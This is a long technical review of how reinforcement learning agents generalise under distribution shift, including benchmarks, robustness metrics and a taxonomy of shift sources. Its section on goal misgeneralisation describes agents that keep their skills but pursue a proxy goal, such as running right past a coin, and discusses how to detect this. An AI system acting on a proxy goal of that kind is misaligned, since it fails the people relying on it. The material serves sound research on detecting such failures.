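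Many experimenters at the time tried to guard against memorisation by adding randomness to the training environment during evaluation. With "sticky actions", the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. This works against Brute, an algorithm that memorises a sequence of moves without looking at the screen, and which had beaten the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. But when Zhang and colleagues tested overfitted neural network agents on their training mazes with sticky actions, random starting positions or both, the scores stayed high. A repeated move leaves such an agent a cell or so off course in a maze it has memorised, and it carries on from there. Adding randomness to the training environment therefore cannot replace testing agents in a new one.

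*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) measured how the gap shrinks as the training set grows. The team designed CoinRun, a platform game that later became part of Procgen. The character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles to a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. The team trained each PPO agent for 256 million steps, regardless of the number of training levels, and repeated the experiment five times with newly drawn training levels. The table gives the average percentage of levels solved for a small convolutional network and a deeper one.

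| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, test | Deeper network, training | Deeper network, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

As the number of training levels rose from 100 to 16,000, the small network's gap between training and test scores fell from 32.7 points to 1.7. About 21 points of that drop came from a better test score and the other 10 from a worse training score, which is a good reason to report both scores. The choice of network made no difference to the test score with 100 levels but changed it by more than 17 points with 4,000. A comparison of architectures on a single small training set would not have shown this difference.

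The number of levels needed varies widely with the task. In a maze game where the agent sees only the cells around it, Cobbe and colleagues still found a gap of more than 5 points with 32,000 levels, and it closed only at about 128,000. By contrast, *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that in some tasks where the seed sets the position of a goal, five training seeds were enough for policies to handle new positions.

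Training on more levels can improve the training score. In a harder version of CoinRun with several coins, the average training score fell from 14.0 with 100 levels to 10.4 with 1,600, then rose to 16.0 with unlimited levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels in a large set serve as a curriculum, where agents learn skills that help with the harder ones.

They also tried several remedies for overfitting with 500 training levels. Making the agent take more random actions during training helped more than standard methods from supervised learning, such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the image. This is compatible with the maze results, because randomness during training can reduce overfitting even though adding randomness to an evaluation on the training levels detects it poorly.

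### New samples, interpolation and extrapolation

The test levels in these experiments came from the same generator as the training levels, so the tests were in-distribution. Under Procgen's usual protocol, agents similarly train on 200 levels of a game for 25 million steps and are then tested on the generator's full range. Success in such a test is evidence of how an agent will perform on further levels from that generator, but little evidence of how it will perform when the generator changes.

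Two other kinds of test, interpolation and extrapolation, need a measurable parameter. Seeds don't work because level 501 isn't meaningfully between levels 500 and 502. Suppose an agent trains in houses whose wall insulation varies evenly from 10 to 20 centimetres. A new house with 14 centimetres is another sample from the same distribution. If the training houses had only 10 or 20 centimetres, a house with 15 would test interpolation, because 15 is out-of-distribution but lies between values seen in training. A house with 30 centimetres tests extrapolation in either case. With several parameters, a test house can also combine familiar values in an unfamiliar way, such as thick insulation with very large windows.

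Kirk and colleagues criticise benchmarks that rely only on generated levels because a new seed changes many things about a level at once, so the experimenter cannot tell which of them an agent fails to handle. They recommend combining a generator with parameters that the experimenter can set directly.

*Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao et al., 2018) uses six control tasks with adjustable parameters. Each task has three versions. The default version fixes the parameters, the random version varies them within a range around the default, and the extreme version sets every parameter outside its random range. For example, HalfCheetah's motor power is 0.90 in the default version, 0.70–1.10 in the random version, and either 0.50–0.70 or 1.10–1.30 in the extreme version.

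They measured success rates instead of returns. A heavier robot uses more energy and so earns less reward for the same walk, but walking 20 metres means the same for both robots. Each algorithm received three scores:

- Default: the success rate after training and testing on the default version.
- Interpolation: the success rate after training and testing on the random version. In the terms above, this is a test on new samples from the same distribution.
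- Extrapolation: the geometric mean of three success rates, from default to random, default to extreme, and random to extreme.

Besides plain A2C and PPO, they tested two methods designed for generalisation. EPOpt concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest returns, here the worst tenth. RL² gives the agent a recurrent network whose memory carries over between episodes in the same environment, so that it can work out what kind of environment it is in. The table shows average success rates in percent over five runs.

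| Algorithm | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | Feed-forward | 78 | 77 | 64 |
| PPO | Feed-forward | 78 | 71 | 48 |
| EPOpt with A2C | Feed-forward | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| EPOpt with PPO | Feed-forward | 85 | 85 | 59 |
| A2C | Recurrent | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| PPO | Recurrent | 27 | 41 | 22 |
| RL² with A2C | Recurrent | 46 | 46 | 34 |
| RL² with PPO | Recurrent | 22 | 30 | 21 |

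Packer and colleagues' experiment shows that the specialised algorithms were hard to train under its conditions. It is much weaker evidence about how they generalise once trained, though the paper's stated key finding is that plain algorithms generalise better. EPOpt improved PPO on all three scores, but it helped in only three of the six tasks and hurt in the others. EPOpt with A2C failed in 98 percent of default episodes, so it had hardly any skill to generalise. RL² with PPO extrapolated about as well as plain PPO with the same kind of network, and both did poorly because they had barely learned the default task.

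The extrapolation score is also hard to interpret, because two of its three parts come from agents trained in a single fixed environment. Only the third part, which trains agents in random environments and tests them in extreme ones, measures how well agents with varied training perform outside their training range. The score is a geometric mean, so the worst result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average. For example, success rates of 90, 50 and 10 percent give a score of 36, while their ordinary average is 50.

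The researchers chose the ranges by hand so that an agent trained on the default version would struggle in the random version and fail in the extreme one. PPO's fall on Hopper, from 86 percent by default to 40 on interpolation and 10 on extrapolation, partly reflects that choice, so the drops don't measure how fragile RL agents are in general. Comparisons between algorithms are less affected, since all of them faced the same ranges.

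### Noise and altered physics

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) asked whether the algorithm with the best training return is also the most robust. They tested agents in five simulated control tasks, adding noise that changed at every step to the observations, actions or physics. They also tested "domain shifts", in which properties such as the robot's weight or the wind changed before an episode and then stayed constant. For each setting, they trained 12 agents and ran 20 test episodes.

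They summarised performance over $N$ increasing strengths of noise or shift by the area under the curve of return against strength:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(\pi) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \Delta\sigma \; J_{\sigma_n}(\pi)$$

Here $\sigma_n$ is one of the strengths and $\Delta\sigma$ is the step between them. Using the area avoids picking one arbitrary strength, but an algorithm that does very well under weak noise and fails under strong noise can get the same area as one that is mediocre throughout.

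Choosing agents by their training return can select the wrong ones for a robot with imperfect sensors. In Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, PPO agents trained with noisy observations had an average training return of 1,424, compared with 3,129 for agents trained without noise. When both groups were tested with noise of the same strength, the agents trained with noise did better, with a return of 3,036 against 2,522.

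Training with noisy actions raised the return under noisy actions from 2,096 to 3,044, but training on varied versions of the robot and its surroundings lowered the return under domain shifts of the same strength from 3,229 to 2,985. Across all five tasks, varied training often helped.

Zhao and colleagues compared training return with test AUC across seven variants of PPO. They calculated 20 correlations, one for each combination of task and type of change, and 18 were negative. They warn that choosing an algorithm by training return will often select the least robust one.

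The evidence that training return and robustness are opposed is weaker than 18 results out of 20 would suggest. With only seven variants, a correlation has to be stronger than about −0.75 to reach the usual level of statistical significance, and only three of the 20 were. The 20 results are also not independent, because they all use the same seven variants. The team had chosen several of these variants because they might improve generalisation, possibly while reducing training return. In Packer and colleagues' table, by contrast, the algorithms that did well in the default setting mostly extrapolated well too. The safer conclusion is that training return is an unreliable guide to robustness.

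### Atari games made easier

A heavier robot may score lower because walking has become harder rather than because the agent overfitted. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tried to rule out this explanation by making games easier. Their software, HackAtari, edits an Atari game's memory while the game runs and offers more than 224 variations of at least 33 games. In one variation of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the cars stand still.

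Testing an agent on an easier version of a game can reveal what it relies on, as Pong shows. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good indication of the ball's height, and earlier work had found that agents rely on it. Maps of which parts of the image influence the agent's decision do not reveal this, because they highlight the ball as well as both paddles. In HackAtari's "lazy enemy" version, the opponent stops moving while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent that relies on the opponent's paddle can then no longer use it to track the ball, while a player who watches the ball is unaffected.

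The team compared agents with about 130 people on 15 games and one variation of each. The people did much better on 11 of the variations, somewhat better on two, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on one. The agents' scores fell on most of the variations. IMPALA, an algorithm that collects experience on many machines at once, was the least affected of the standard methods, but its score still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15. All the agents had trained with sticky actions, which again did not prevent the drop in scores.

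The researchers selected variations on which most agents got worse and on which they expected people to hold steady or improve, so these figures do not estimate how agents perform after a typical change. The people had also practised the original game for up to half an hour beforehand and could keep learning during the 15-minute test, whereas the agents' weights were frozen, so part of the human improvement may come from practice or adaptation. Still, every type of agent lost performance on average across a wider set of about 30 variations of 17 games.

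Even there, IMPALA's average stayed above human-expert level. An agent can have a large relative loss and still score high. Which measure matters depends on whether the user wants to understand what the agent has learned or only needs it to play well.

Changes in the reward complicate some of the comparisons. In the altered Bank Heist, police cars chase the player constantly, but each successful robbery earns more. A change in score therefore reflects both how the agent's play has changed and the higher reward per robbery.

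Researchers have since tried to make agents less brittle by changing how the screen is presented to them, for example by giving them the locations of objects instead of every pixel. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) tests this in Boxing by changing the two fighters' colours. An agent that learned from pixels fell from 96 points to −2, while one that received a separate map for each type of object went from 99 to 98.5.

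In the maze game Amidar, the same two kinds of agent were vulnerable to different visual changes. When the player's character changed its appearance, the pixel agent fell from 565 points to 150, while the agent with object maps was unaffected. When the enemies turned into pigs, the pixel agent scored 555, but the agent with object maps fell from 526 to 108, probably because the new enemies appeared on a different map from the old ones. A third agent, whose input marked where objects were but not their types, coped with both changes. Object maps made the agent robust to some changes in appearance but not others, so it would be wrong to call it "robust to visual shifts".

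A later study from the same group, *Do Object Channels Improve Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2026), reports that such maps substantially improve zero-shot robustness in altered Atari games without much loss in the original ones. Combining the maps with the raw pixels also beat pixels alone. Decision-tree agents that work from lists of objects had also done relatively well in HackAtari, losing less than 30 percent on nine of the 15 variations. They still failed on many changes to the rules of play, a problem that describing the objects cannot fix.

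Newer tests try to isolate the cause of a failure more carefully. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changed colours in Breakout, a game in which a ball knocks out bricks. One test recoloured the bricks, and another recoloured the score display and the wall above. Both changes affected a similar number of pixels, so a difference between the results cannot come simply from how much of the screen changed. The study also tested ten agents per algorithm after every million training steps, which can show when robustness appears or disappears.

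*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether agents cope better with shifted objects if they receive relative instead of absolute positions. It tests them on 13 Atari games, with HackAtari variations and random displacements that never occur in training. The positions come directly from the game's memory, so errors in recognising objects on the screen cannot affect the result.

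### Skilled agents with the wrong goal

Every test level in the original CoinRun had its coin at the far right. An agent that heads for the coin and one that simply runs right would therefore solve the same levels, and testing them on thousands more levels from the same generator would not show which was which.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents in a video game with a coin at the end of the level, then tested them with the coin at random points in the level. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end, but they generally ignored the coin. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation: the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. It contrasts this with a failure of capability, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible.

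The two failures can produce the same return. Suppose two CoinRun agents each collect the coin in half of the test levels. In the other half, one agent dies and the other runs past the coin to the end of the level. With 10 points per coin, both average 5 points per level. The agent that dies needs practice with obstacles, while the one that runs past the coin needs training levels in which the coin is not always at the end.

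Return can also fail to reveal the problem at all. In another experiment, agents collected keys in a maze and used them to open chests, earning a reward for each chest opened. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so gathering every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. An agent that does this and then opens every chest gets the full undiscounted return, and only its discounted return is lower because of the delay.

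Goal misgeneralisation differs from a badly designed reward. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo earns points both for punching monkeys and for reaching her joey. Blüml and colleagues report that trained agents prioritise punching. If that strategy earns more points, the agent is doing what the reward favours. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, scores badly on the reward it was trained on.

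More training levels of the same kind do not help. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, trained an agent on 100,000 levels, far more than the 16,000 that nearly closed the ordinary generalisation gap, and the agent still moved right, past the coin. Breaking the link between the coin and the end of the level does help. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2 percent of the training levels had randomly placed coins.

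Coins may not need to appear everywhere during training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the CoinRun experiment and reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Results were less encouraging in mazes, where Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese that was always in a region near the upper right corner. They had to make that region quite large before the agents stopped using the corner as a guide.

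### Telling lost skill from a changed goal

The simplest extra measurement is to count how episodes end. In CoinRun, an agent can get the coin, die, get stuck or reach the end without the coin. If it often reaches the end without the coin, it may have learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues counted deaths and stuck agents on the ordinary levels, and missed coins on the levels where the coin had been moved. Counting every outcome on both sets would be better, because it would show whether agents died or got stuck more often when the coin was moved.

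Outcome counts need a baseline because an agent can run into a coin by accident. In the follow-up study, the trained agent collected the coin in 59.1 percent of the altered levels, compared with 55.5 percent for a baseline agent. The researchers suggest that this small advantage may come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava, rather than from seeking coins. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would hit an invisible coin. Their agents hit the coin slightly more often than this, so the coin may have influenced them a little.

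Further experiments can identify which goal the agent has picked up by separating two features that always occurred together in training and recording which one the agent follows. A CoinRun level ends at a wall, so an agent that runs right might be heading for the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. They also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89 percent of the time, so it was following colour more than shape.

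Evidence from inside the agent is less conclusive. The team compared the PPO critic's estimates of return for 950 images of the game, with and without a coin. The coin made no significant difference, while being near the end of the level raised the estimate a lot. This partly agrees with the agent's behaviour. But the critic gave its highest values just before the wall, and the actor, which chooses the moves, ran past that spot, so inferring the agent's goal from the critic alone would have given the wrong answer.

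Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test. Let $\tau$ be a trajectory, the record of what an agent saw and did. They calculate how probable $\tau$ is if it came from an "agent" pursuing some reward function $R$, and how probable it is if it came from a "device", a policy $d$ that responds to situations without pursuing anything:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\text{agt}}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\text{dev}}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d)$$

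The weights $\eta$ are the prior probabilities of each reward function or device, assigned before anyone has seen the behaviour. When the return is low, the policy has misgeneralised its goal if $p_{\text{agt}}$ is larger than $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average, and has lost its skill if $p_{\text{dev}}$ is larger.

The test was run in a small grid where any accessible square could be the goal. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, while one that had memorised a single route and moved randomly elsewhere had a probability of 0.07. A policy that found the goal wherever it was also scored 0.9999, so the test must be combined with the return, which distinguishes this policy from the first.

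The calculation is feasible in a grid because someone can list every possible goal. In a large environment there are too many goals to list, and the prior probabilities are hard to justify, as Langosco and colleagues acknowledge. The simpler methods are more practical for a heating controller. Suppose a controller was trained only in houses that were empty on weekdays, and its return drops when somebody works from home. An experimenter can vary the time and the occupancy separately. If the controller turns the heating down at nine o'clock whether or not anyone is in, and holds the lower temperature accurately, it can still control the temperature but is responding to the time rather than the occupancy.

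## Specifying a shift: what changes, when, and by how much

The controller that turns the heating down at nine o'clock may still cope well with a new winter, but calling it "robust to distribution shift" after testing it only on the weather would be misleading. Wibowo and colleagues argue that such claims are incomplete until they state which part of the interaction changed and when. They classified 11 published experiments on changed environments and found that each tested only some of the possible kinds of change. In their own experiments, the change that DQN recovered from best was the one that hurt PPO most, so a single test could have made either algorithm look more robust.

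### Five places where a change can enter

One step of interaction involves a state $s$, an observation $o$, an action $a$, the next state $s'$ and a reward $r$. The joint probability of all five is a product of conditional probabilities. Wibowo and colleagues simplify the product by assuming that, once the state and action are known, what the agent saw makes no further difference to the next state or the reward:

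$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o \mid s)\;p(a \mid s,o)\;p(s' \mid s,a)\;p(r \mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor is a possible source of shift. The first is a separate source only at the start of an episode, because the dynamics produce every later state. In a 30-by-30 grid built to show all five in one setting, an agent walks past ten obstacles to a target and sees only the cells around it.

| Source | Factor | Before the shift | After the shift |
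|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state | $p(s)$ at the start | The agent starts on the bottom side | The agent starts on the right side |
| Observation | $p(o \mid s)$ | The agent's view is accurate | The view is displaced by one cell along both axes |
| Policy implementation | $p(a \mid s,o)$ | The agent chooses using its network's exact outputs | The agent chooses using rounded outputs |
| Dynamics | $p(s' \mid s,a)$ | Obstacles stand still | Obstacles move one cell per step |
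| Reward | $p(r \mid s,a,s')$ | −0.0001 for a move, −10 for an obstacle, +10 for the target | −0.1 for a move, −1 for an obstacle, +1 for the target |

A heating controller could face all five kinds of shift: the owners return from holiday to a freezing house (initial state), someone puts a lamp next to the thermometer (observation), the manufacturer moves the network to a cheaper chip that rounds the network's numbers (policy implementation), a wall starts to leak heat (dynamics), and the electricity tariff goes up (reward).

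Policy implementation covers only changes in how the same weights produce actions, such as rounding, pruning or different hardware, so learning does not count.

A change in the reward can affect behaviour only if the agent is still learning. In the grid, the penalty for a 50-cell walk rises from 0.005 to 5, while the value of reaching the target falls from 10 to 1. An agent that keeps learning may respond to this, but a frozen policy does not take reward as input, so it will behave as before and only its score will change. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a software library for training and testing robust algorithms, therefore applies reward shifts during training and tests the resulting agents in the nominal environment.

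### When the change happens

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish three regimes. In the OOD regime, the change comes between training and test. For example, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis changed a pendulum's mass only for the evaluation. In the non-stationary regime, the change comes while the agent is interacting with its environment. For example, Hickman, Lu and Prince moved some of the dangerous cells in a grid while an agent was in use, and the agent updated its model of the dangers whenever it ran into one. The combined regime has both kinds of change, as when a controller trained in a simulator is then used in a real house whose owner later adds insulation.

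The regime does not fully determine whether an agent could adapt. RL², the method whose memory carries over between episodes, can adjust to a new maze even though its weights are frozen, and Wibowo and colleagues still class its maze tests as OOD. A report on robustness therefore has to mention any such memory, as well as whether the weights could change.

### Two changes that hide each other

Wibowo and colleagues show that a shift can leave the distribution of observations unchanged. In their example, an agent starts on the left of a room with probability 0.7, and its camera shows the correct side. After the shift, the agent starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, so the camera still shows the agent on the left with probability 0.7.

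| True side | Side in the image | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.7 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0 | 0.3 |
| Right | Left | 0 | 0.7 |
| Right | Right | 0.3 | 0 |

The image shows "left" with probability 0.7 both before and after the shift. Either change alone would have lowered that probability to 0.3, so a monitor that counts images would detect either one alone but miss the two together. A policy that heads for the middle of the room moves the agent right when the image shows it on the left. After the shift, that move is in the wrong direction every time.

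The joint distribution of states and observations does change, as every row of the table shows. Wibowo and colleagues argue that changes in several factors can never cancel out in the full joint distribution, provided they affect situations that occur, because each factor controls a different part of the interaction. The changes can only appear to cancel when part of the interaction is hidden. In this example, they stop appearing to cancel once the agent moves, because the image moves in the wrong direction.

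An experimenter who introduces a shift knows its source, but a landlord who sees only higher bills does not. The paper leaves open how to identify an unknown source from the data.

### Disputed classifications

Researchers disagree about how to classify some common changes. Wibowo and colleagues count a recoloured background as an initial-state shift, because the colour is part of the scene the simulator sets up at the start. They treat weather and lighting in a driving simulator the same way, unless the lighting changes during the episode, which makes it a dynamics shift. They class moving the camera as an observation shift. Kirk and colleagues put weather and lighting for self-driving cars under the observation function, and Chen and colleagues say changes in colour, lighting and blur mainly affect the observation.

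The dispute is about what the state includes. *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), a survey, reserves the observation category for changes that affect the observation but not the underlying state. Repainting the walls therefore changes the state if the state includes their colour, but changes only the observation if the state consists of positions and speeds. The agent receives the same pixels under either description, so its performance is the same.

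The choice still affects what researchers conclude about the literature. Wibowo and colleagues report that none of the 11 studies they reviewed tested an observation shift. But one of those studies, by Slaoui and colleagues, changed background colours between training and evaluation, which would probably count as an observation shift under the convention of Kirk and colleagues. The apparent gap is therefore partly a result of the definition.

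Noise in the agent's actions is also hard to classify. In *Robust Gymnasium*, a collection of more than 60 tasks for testing robustness, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) treat altered actions as a source of shift separate from the environment. Chen and colleagues do the same. Wibowo and colleagues assign the noise to the dynamics because they take $a$ to be the action before anything disturbs it. But when they introduce the factorisation, they describe $a$ as the executed action, which would place the noise in policy implementation. An experimenter can avoid the ambiguity by describing the change itself ("we added noise to each motor command after the network produced it") along with its label.

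### A specification that others can repeat

Reproducing a test requires more than the names of the source and regime. Chen and colleagues describe each shift with seven fields: source, factor, mode, magnitude, resampling rule, an optional schedule and a seed. The factor is the quantity that changes, and the mode is how the change is constructed. The table shows three of their tests on Hopper, the one-legged robot, in this form. "Gear" is a multiplier on each motor's force.

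| Field | Weak motors | Fading motors | Noisy sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Dynamics | Dynamics | Observation |
| Factor | Gear | Gear | All sensor readings |
| Mode | Parametric (a set value) | Non-stationary | Stochastic |
| Magnitude | ×0.8 | ×1.0 falling to ×0.8 | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 0.10 |
| Resampling rule | Fixed | Fixed | New draw every step |
| Schedule | None | Linear over 1,000 steps | None |
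| Seed | No effect | No effect | Fixes the noise |

The first two tests both reach a gear of 0.8, but they're quite different for the robot. When the motors fade, a robot that falls at step 200 has never had a gear below 0.96.

How often the simulator resamples a random shift can matter as much as the shift's magnitude. Suppose a thermometer's errors have a standard deviation of 1°C. If each reading's error is independent, the average error over a day's 96 readings is typically about 0.1°C. If the simulator draws one error and keeps it all winter, the controller may hold the house a degree too cold until spring. Readers can't tell which case was tested if a report gives only "observation noise of 1°C".

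The library also has two sources that are missing from the list of five, the first of which is latency. Hopper's controller acts every 8 milliseconds, and in one test each command takes effect one step late. The next state then depends on an earlier action that is not in $p(s' \mid s,a)$. Adding the queue of waiting commands to the state turns the delay into a dynamics shift, but a separate label is easier to understand.

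The second is a change in the scene or the meaning of the task, which Chen and colleagues call a semantic shift. In one test, the place where a robot arm has to push an object moves by 25 centimetres. A semantic shift can affect the observation, dynamics and reward together, so it overlaps with the other categories.

None of the seven fields describes what the agent trained on, which helps determine whether a test is OOD. Chen and colleagues include a version of SAC that trains on three robot tasks with gravity, body shape and gear varying between 0.9 and 1.1 times their normal values. The mildest tests on those tasks set one of these parameters to 0.9 or 1.1 times normal, which is at the edge of that version's training range but outside ordinary SAC's.

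### Equal numbers, unequal shifts

Gu and colleagues trained PPO on HalfCheetah without noise, then tested it with random noise of the same standard deviation in either the observations or the actions. Wibowo and colleagues calculated the percentage losses from the published returns. At a standard deviation of 0.10, observation noise cut the return from 5,751 to 901, a loss of 84 percent, while action noise cut it to 3,790, a loss of 34 percent. At 0.15, the losses were 89 percent with observation noise and 47 percent with action noise.

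Wibowo and colleagues warn that equal standard deviations are not necessarily equally strong shifts, so these figures do not show that PPO is more sensitive to sensor errors than to motor errors. HalfCheetah has 17 observations and six actions, in different units. An error of 0.10 is about 6 degrees in a joint angle but a twentieth of the range in a motor command, and deciding which is larger requires a further assumption.

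Chen and colleagues partly address this problem by scaling the noise in each sensor reading by that reading's normal spread. This makes sensors with different units comparable, but it does not account for how much the policy depends on each reading.

The size of a change in the input can also be a poor predictor of its effect. Chen and colleagues tested a robot policy that uses camera images to insert a battery into a computer mouse, scoring it by how closely its movements followed a recorded demonstration. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13 percent but cut performance to a third, whereas a change in brightness altered them about seven times as much and barely reduced it. Blur probably removes the edges the robot needs to locate the battery, while a change in brightness leaves them in place.

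Chen and colleagues group most of their tests into four levels of severity, Q1 to Q4, which they set separately for each task and factor. Q4 on one task can therefore be a smaller change than Q1 on another. For gear, which scales the motors' force, Q4 on Hopper is 0.6 or 1.4 times the normal value, while Q1 on a task where a robot arm reaches for a point is 0.4 times. The arm's four levels are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 2, so doubling the force ranks as more severe than cutting it to a tenth. That ranking follows from taking each value's difference from 1, whereas using ratios would make the doubling less severe than the cut. The levels work for comparing algorithms on one task, but an average over all the Q4 tests mixes very different changes.

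### Measuring the distance between traffic patterns

One candidate for a common scale for all shifts is a statistical distance between the training and test conditions. Tonguz and Taschin (2025), in *Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov Distance for Measuring Distribution Shift in Machine Learning*, tried this with traffic lights. They trained a DQN agent on a simulated crossroads in Orem, Utah, using real vehicle counts from 7 to 8 one morning, and tested it on other hours of the same day. They described the traffic by the share of vehicles in each of eight phases, which are sets of movements through the crossroads. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) distance between two distributions is the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and can't exceed 1.

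| Hour | KS distance from training | Share of vehicles that got through | Travel time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 am | 0 | 0.98 | 74 |
| 9–10 am | 0.032 | 0.89 | 221 |
| 2–3 pm | 0.067 | 0.70 | 315 |
| 5–6 pm | 0.069 | 0.66 | 635 |

Performance generally falls as the distance grows, but the two afternoon hours are almost equally far from the training hour, and the travel time in one is twice that in the other. The distance uses only each phase's share of the traffic, so it ignores the number of vehicles. If traffic doubled in every phase, the KS distance would be zero, but the junction could still jam.

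Tonguz and Taschin recognised this problem and simulated 91 combinations of distance and traffic volume. On average, an increase of 0.02 in the distance raised travel time by 42 percent, and 500 extra vehicles raised it by 76 percent. They suggest that a transport department could stop using an agent at a distance of 0.04, where travel time roughly doubles. In their own data, however, this rule would have kept the agent in service between 9 and 10 am, when travel time had already tripled at a distance of only 0.032.

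It is also unclear what they calculated. Their text describes the gap between cumulative distributions, but their formula for traffic takes the largest difference in any single phase's share. Suppose four phases each have 25 percent of the traffic in training, and 35, 35, 15 and 15 percent in the test. The largest difference in a share is 0.10, but the largest cumulative gap is 0.20, because the first two phases together have gained 20 points. Renumbering the phases so that the test shares run 35, 15, 35 and 15 reduces the largest cumulative gap to 0.10, although the traffic is the same. Phases have no natural order, so comparing single shares makes more sense here, but it doesn't give the KS distance.

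The scale is also uncertain. The description of the 91 simulations lists seven distances from 0 to 0.6, but an appendix shows distances for the same experiment only up to 0.12. If the steps were 0.1 rather than 0.02, the cut-off would be wrong by a factor of five.

Even with these details settled, the extra delay would be hard to interpret, because Tonguz and Taschin ran no other controller in the changed traffic. Some of the extra delay may come from traffic patterns that would slow down any controller, including one trained on them.

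### Estimating regret without retraining

Birkbeck, Sobey and colleagues (2024), in *CHIRPs*, start from the harm a change does to an agent and then look for a cheap way to predict it. Their measure of harm is regret, the amount by which the old policy falls short of the best policy for the new environment. For an old environment $M$ and a new one $M'$, each with a single best policy, the scaled regret is

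$$\mathrm{SOPR}(M, M') = \frac{J_{M'}(\pi^{+}_{M'}) - J_{M'}(\pi^{+}_{M})}{J_{M'}(\pi^{+}_{M'}) - J_{M'}(\pi^{-}_{M'})}$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the best policy for the environment in its subscript and $\pi^{-}$ the worst. The result is 0 if the old policy is still the best available and 1 if it is as bad as possible.

Suppose the best controller for a sound house scores −20 there and −60 in a leaking house. In the leaking house, the best controller scores −40 and the worst −140. The first controller's return falls by 40, but 20 of that is unavoidable because the leaking house is harder to heat. The scaled regret is (−40 + 60) / (−40 + 140) = 0.2, which counts only the avoidable 20 and so addresses the objection to the traffic study.

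The drawback is cost, since finding the best policy means training new agents for every change. Birkbeck and colleagues therefore propose proxies, which they call change-induced regret proxies, or CHIRPs. Their example uses the Wasserstein distance:

$$W_1(M, M') = \inf_{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\kappa}\,\lVert x - y \rVert$$

Here $x$ is an outcome in $M$ (the next state and reward), $y$ is an outcome in $M'$, and $\kappa$ is a way of pairing the two sets of outcomes. The distance is the smallest average gap that any pairing can give. In practice, the researchers sample states and actions, try each in both environments and compare the outcomes. If the leaking house always ends a step 0.3°C cooler and nothing else differs, the distance is 0.3. On MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the sampling took about ten seconds per pair of environments and required no training.

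They first checked the proxy in a 20 by 20 grid, where they could calculate regret exactly. Over 10,500 variants with different starting points and goals, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.875. They then trained 200 SAC agents on ten MetaWorld tasks and exposed them to growing sensor and motor errors. The correlation fell to 0.60, partly because these agents mostly either succeeded or failed outright, while the distance grows gradually. At that correlation, a linear fit would explain only 36 percent of the variation in regret.

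The researchers also point out that the proxy ignores the direction of the shift. The Wasserstein distance from $M$ to $M'$ is the same as the distance from $M'$ to $M$, but the regret can be very different. For example, an agent trained to walk straight across an empty room never arrives if a wall is put in its way. An agent trained with the wall still takes a small detour after the wall is removed, but loses little.

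The distance is zero for some shifts. It compares what follows from a given state and action, so changing only where episodes begin does not affect it, although an agent that rarely visited the new starting area in training may do badly there. Rounding in the policy's implementation does not affect it either, because the environment stays the same.

Raw distances also depend on the units of the state, and the same distance can affect agents differently in different environments. MetaWorld agents lost all their performance at much smaller distances than agents in the grid. To correct for this, Birkbeck and colleagues fit a separate curve for each environment that converts distance into expected regret. Fitting the curve requires measuring regret, the laborious step the proxy was meant to replace. The effort is worthwhile only if the same curve then works for many further changes in that environment.

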